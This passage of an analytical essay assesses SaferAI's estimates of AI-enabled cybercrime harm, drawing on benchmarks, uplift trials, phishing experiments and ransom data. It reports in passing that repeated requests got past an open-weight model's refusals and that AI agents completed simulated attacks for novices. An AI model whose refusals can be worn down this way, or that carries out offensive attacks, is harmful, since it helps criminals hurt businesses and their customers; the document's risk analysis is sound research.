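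The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months in October 2026, when the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. With a lag of six or seven months, attackers could by about May 2026 have downloaded AI as capable as the best of October 2025.

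Safeguards on open-weight models offer little protection. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but repeating the request a few times got past the refusal. Another open-weight model, GLM-5.2, refused none of the offensive hacking tasks in SaferAI's testing, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

Full access is therefore a reasonable assumption for an AI that is at least half a year old, but it probably overstates attackers' access to the newest models. The assumption can hold even for those, since the extortionist and the Chinese group that Anthropic caught in 2025 were using Anthropic's AI. SaferAI left access out of its formula because people could still get around the safeguards on leading models, but says it could add the probability of access as a factor.

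Accounting for the share of gangs that use AI could make a large difference. If 40% of the small-business gangs had the AI of October 2025 and the rest had none, expected harm would be about $161 million instead of $246 million. A gang that can download a capable model may still not use it, because it may not know how to run it or may already make enough money without it.

### Cybench and BountyBench in 2026

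SaferAI's "state of the art" setting assumes an AI that scores 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench, while its "saturated" setting assumes one that can solve every task in both benchmarks.

AI has reached the saturated level on Cybench. *Section 3*, an online summary of the security results in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, gives scores of 100% for that model and for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Anthropic ran 35 of the 40 challenges and no longer considers the benchmark informative enough about the best models. VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts* gives a score of 93% for leading models. On AISI's own short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as Opus 4.6, so attackers can probably download an AI close to the saturated level.

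SaferAI's 12.5% was one of three BountyBench scores from 2025, and no score from 2026 appears to be public. The 12.5% measures how often an AI could find a flaw without being told what to look for. *BountyBench* (2025) also reports that the best AI could exploit 67.5% of the flaws and fix 90%. A gang that attacks through publicly known flaws only needs to exploit them, so 12.5% may have understated how useful AI already was to such a gang.

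The missing score matters more than the Cybench result, because BountyBench informs the estimates that rise most in the small-business model, such as the number of gangs. Combining the rounded most likely values for the two settings shows what each benchmark contributes:

| Cybench level | BountyBench level | Expected annual harm |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | October 2025 | $246 million |
| Saturated | October 2025 | About $260 million |
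| October 2025 | Saturated | About $520 million |
| Saturated | Saturated | $555 million |

Solving all of Cybench therefore adds only about 6% to the estimate. The estimate for the AI of late 2026 could be near $260 million or near $555 million, depending almost entirely on a score that nobody seems to have published.

Other tests suggest that it is well above the October 2025 level. *ExploitBench* (2026) tests whether AI can attack a modern web browser through known bugs. Mythos Preview took full control of the program for 18 of 41 bugs, while the models then available to the public mostly got no further than crashing it. By late October, Epoch AI had found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. These results involve known bugs, but the Hugging Face intrusion used unknown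 ones.

A saturated benchmark also cannot measure further progress in AI. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that GPT-5.5 and the April version of Mythos Preview looked similar on tests that both had nearly mastered, although Mythos was much better at developing attacks. SaferAI's model would estimate the same expected harm for both once they had solved every task.

New tests of AI hacking skills are replacing the old ones. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) describes a benchmark from the testing company Irregular whose tasks include taking over machines remotely and reaching restricted networks. Switching to it would make SaferAI's models more current, but experts would have to estimate what each new score means for every factor. If benchmarks last only a few months and each round of human estimates takes weeks or months, the estimates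 may be out of date by the time they appear.

### Experiments on uplift

Experiments can replace some of these judgements by comparing people who have AI with people who don't. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 157 participants, which AISI commissioned from RAND. Participants tried to complete three simulated multi-step attacks, and half of them could use AI chatbots from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

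AI generally made no statistically significant difference to whether people completed an attack. On the easiest attack, it raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical skills. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. Among those who completed an attack, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, but these differences weren't significant either.

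The trial could easily have missed a real effect. If half the participants were novices and about half of those succeeded, the margin of error on the difference in success rates would be about 22 percentage points. SaferAI's small-business model predicts a much smaller change, from a 6.4% chance of success to 10.4%. Reliably detecting a change that small would take about 1,500 participants, nearly ten times as many as RAND had. The result therefore doesn't contradict SaferAI's estimate, which in any case concerns organised gangs.

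Refusals also reduced the benefit. Half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. SaferAI assumes unrestricted access, which would remove this obstacle.

The trial's results looked out of date less than a month after publication. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an AI agent that can run programs on its own, using models available in April 2026. It solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person intervened only when a process stopped responding. In the original trial, people with chatbots had eight hours and still mostly failed the harder challenges.

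For attacks like these, uplift to a novice went from barely measurable to nearly complete within a year. A model that extrapolated from the trial would have missed this. SaferAI at least asks in advance what a stronger AI would change. But nobody was defending the target systems in RAND's challenges or AISI's simulated networks. Sperisen and colleagues call for tests with defenders who can detect and stop an attack.

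Evidence conflicts on who benefits most from AI. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (IT Brief New Zealand, 2026) reports that in a hacking competition with 1,078 teams, 120 of them using AI agents, AI helped experienced teams considerably but less-skilled teams did worse. RAND's trial weakly suggested the reverse. The trial's comparison is fairer because it used random assignment, while teams that bring AI agents to a competition may differ from the others in many ways. This matters for SaferAI's estimates because helping novices would mainly add attackers, while helping experts would mainly make existing attackers more successful.

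Phishing is easier to study in realistic conditions. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute, describes a field experiment with 7,741 participants in which personalised emails written by AI got 2.4 times as many clicks as generic phishing. Personalising an email automatically cost about $0.03. The experiment is better evidence for the phishing scenario than any hacking benchmark, but it covers only one step, because a victim who clicks may not go on to pay a false invoice. Much of the gain comes from personalisation, which criminals could already do by hand, so AI's main contribution may be to make it cheap enough to use on thousands of targets.

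### Whether attacks and losses can refute the estimates

Experiments can test individual factors, but testing the predicted harm requires data on real losses, and a single scenario is too narrow for that. In the small-business model, ransoms rise from about $20 million a year without AI to about $110 million at saturation. That increase equals about 11% of the $813 million in ransom payments that Chainalysis counted worldwide in 2024. SaferAI notes that ransoms can vary wildly from year to year, which could easily hide a change of that size.

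A broader effect would be much easier to see. If AI multiplied all ransom payments by as much as it does in this scenario, the total would exceed $4 billion. This supports Murray and colleagues' argument that annual figures can show when a prediction is badly wrong, at least if it predicts a large effect across a whole category of crime.

The prediction also depends on attackers having full access to AI and on defences staying the same. If ransom payments didn't rise, SaferAI could say that few gangs had adopted AI or that companies had improved their security. Either explanation might be true, but unless there were evidence for it, the prediction would be as hard to refute as the security claims that Herley criticises. To make the prediction testable, SaferAI would have to state in advance how it would measure adoption and defences.

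A rise in losses would not confirm the estimates either, because ransomware has grown before without AI. To test them, researchers need to know how AI contributed to each attack, and victims often can't tell. Murray and colleagues say that all of these models are hard to validate because data on harm directly linked to AI is scarce.

AI developers can see some criminal uses of AI that victims can't. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, according to Tokenfeed's *AI is now doing the hard part of hacking for you*. About two-thirds had used AI to write malware, and the share Anthropic rated as medium or high risk rose from 33% to 56% in six months. This is direct evidence that criminals use AI, but it doesn't show how often their attacks succeeded or what they cost. The rise could also mean Anthropic got better at catching serious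 attackers, or that less serious ones moved to open-weight models.

The number of newly reported software flaws is another ambiguous sign. It jumped after Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. But spending on the search for flaws surged at the same time, according to jc-aiwiki's summary of Epoch AI's analysis, so we can't tell from the jump how much better the AI was at finding them.

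Known software flaws now cause a much smaller share of the insurer Resilience's losses than they did in late 2024. This drop doesn't settle whether the small-business model, in which AI helps gangs break in through software flaws, is wrong. The share could have fallen because other attacks grew faster or because Resilience's customers installed updates sooner. A better test would track the number of attempted and successful break-ins among similar companies and record which attackers used AI.

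### Published estimates and unstated judgements

SaferAI defends its figures mainly by arguing that publishing them lets experts find exactly where they disagree. This worked in its pilot, where the two groups disagreed most about AI that could solve the hardest puzzles. In the larger exercise, the human experts' disagreement about quantities grew with the AI's ability, but their disagreement about probabilities did not. This is a reason to study how many people would become attackers and how much damage they would do, which hacking benchmarks cannot measure.

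The benefit is smaller in the eight scenarios with simulated experts, since the similar answers of one language model may hide disagreements that real experts would have. Experts can agree on every individual factor and still reject the total. For example, an expert may think that companies will respond to rising losses, but the questionnaire has no place to record this. SaferAI could expose such disagreements by asking the same experts to estimate total harm and investigating any large gap from the model's total. The individual estimates would still be useful, because narrow questions are easier to answer and the answers show where the harm comes from.

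Reporting the results in wide bands would hide differences between them and still understate their uncertainty. Murray and colleagues describe a proposal by Wisakanto and others to use such bands for likelihood and severity instead of precise figures. Suppose each band covered a tenfold range, with one running from $100 million to $1 billion. SaferAI's three values for small-business ransomware, $104 million, $246 million and $555 million, would all fall in that band, despite the fivefold increase. Yet the 90% range for the scenario behind the middle value, $8.8 million to $1.75 billion, would spread across four bands. Giving each figure with its range would show both the increase and the uncertainty.

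Developers instead use capability thresholds, which also depend on judgement. Amazon's threshold applies if AI gives a moderately skilled attacker "material uplift" beyond other public tools, and Microsoft's applies if it gives "meaningful uplift". Applying either threshold requires estimating how much better an attacker would do with the AI. SaferAI asks its experts for the same kind of estimate, but it publishes a number and a range.

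Meta's threshold starts from an outcome, the automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network, and links it to an AI's ability to solve complex hacking challenges at a professional level. An AI could solve such challenges and still fail against a company whose staff notice the attack. Whoever applies the threshold has to judge how likely that is, but the threshold gives no probability for others to dispute. When Jackson and colleagues reviewed developers' frameworks, Cohere, Naver and Nvidia acknowledged cyber risk but set no threshold for it.

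With a threshold, a developer can require safeguards as soon as an AI can carry out a dangerous task, without first estimating how many criminals will use it or what the damage will cost. This helps when a wrong damage estimate could delay a necessary precaution. SaferAI's models are more useful for comparing precautions, because a developer can use them to ask which steps of an attack a safeguard would make harder and how much harm that might prevent.

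SaferAI points to nuclear power as an industry where early quantitative models improved over time. The reactor study that Bejtlich cited drew heavy criticism, and the US nuclear regulator withdrew its support for parts of it in 1979. But the study had found that small failures and human errors contributed more to the risk than the catastrophic pipe breaks that regulators had focused on. The accident at Three Mile Island later that year began with a minor fault that operators misunderstood.

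The comparison with the reactor study supports publishing a model before its totals are reliable, because the study's account of how accidents happen proved useful even while experts disputed its probabilities. It gives less reason to expect SaferAI's totals to become accurate in the same way. Nuclear engineers could collect failure records over decades for pumps and valves, which, unlike attackers, don't adapt to safety measures. Within nine months of SaferAI's October 2025 estimates, AI had mastered one of SaferAI's two benchmarks and carried out an intrusion that none of its nine scenarios covered.
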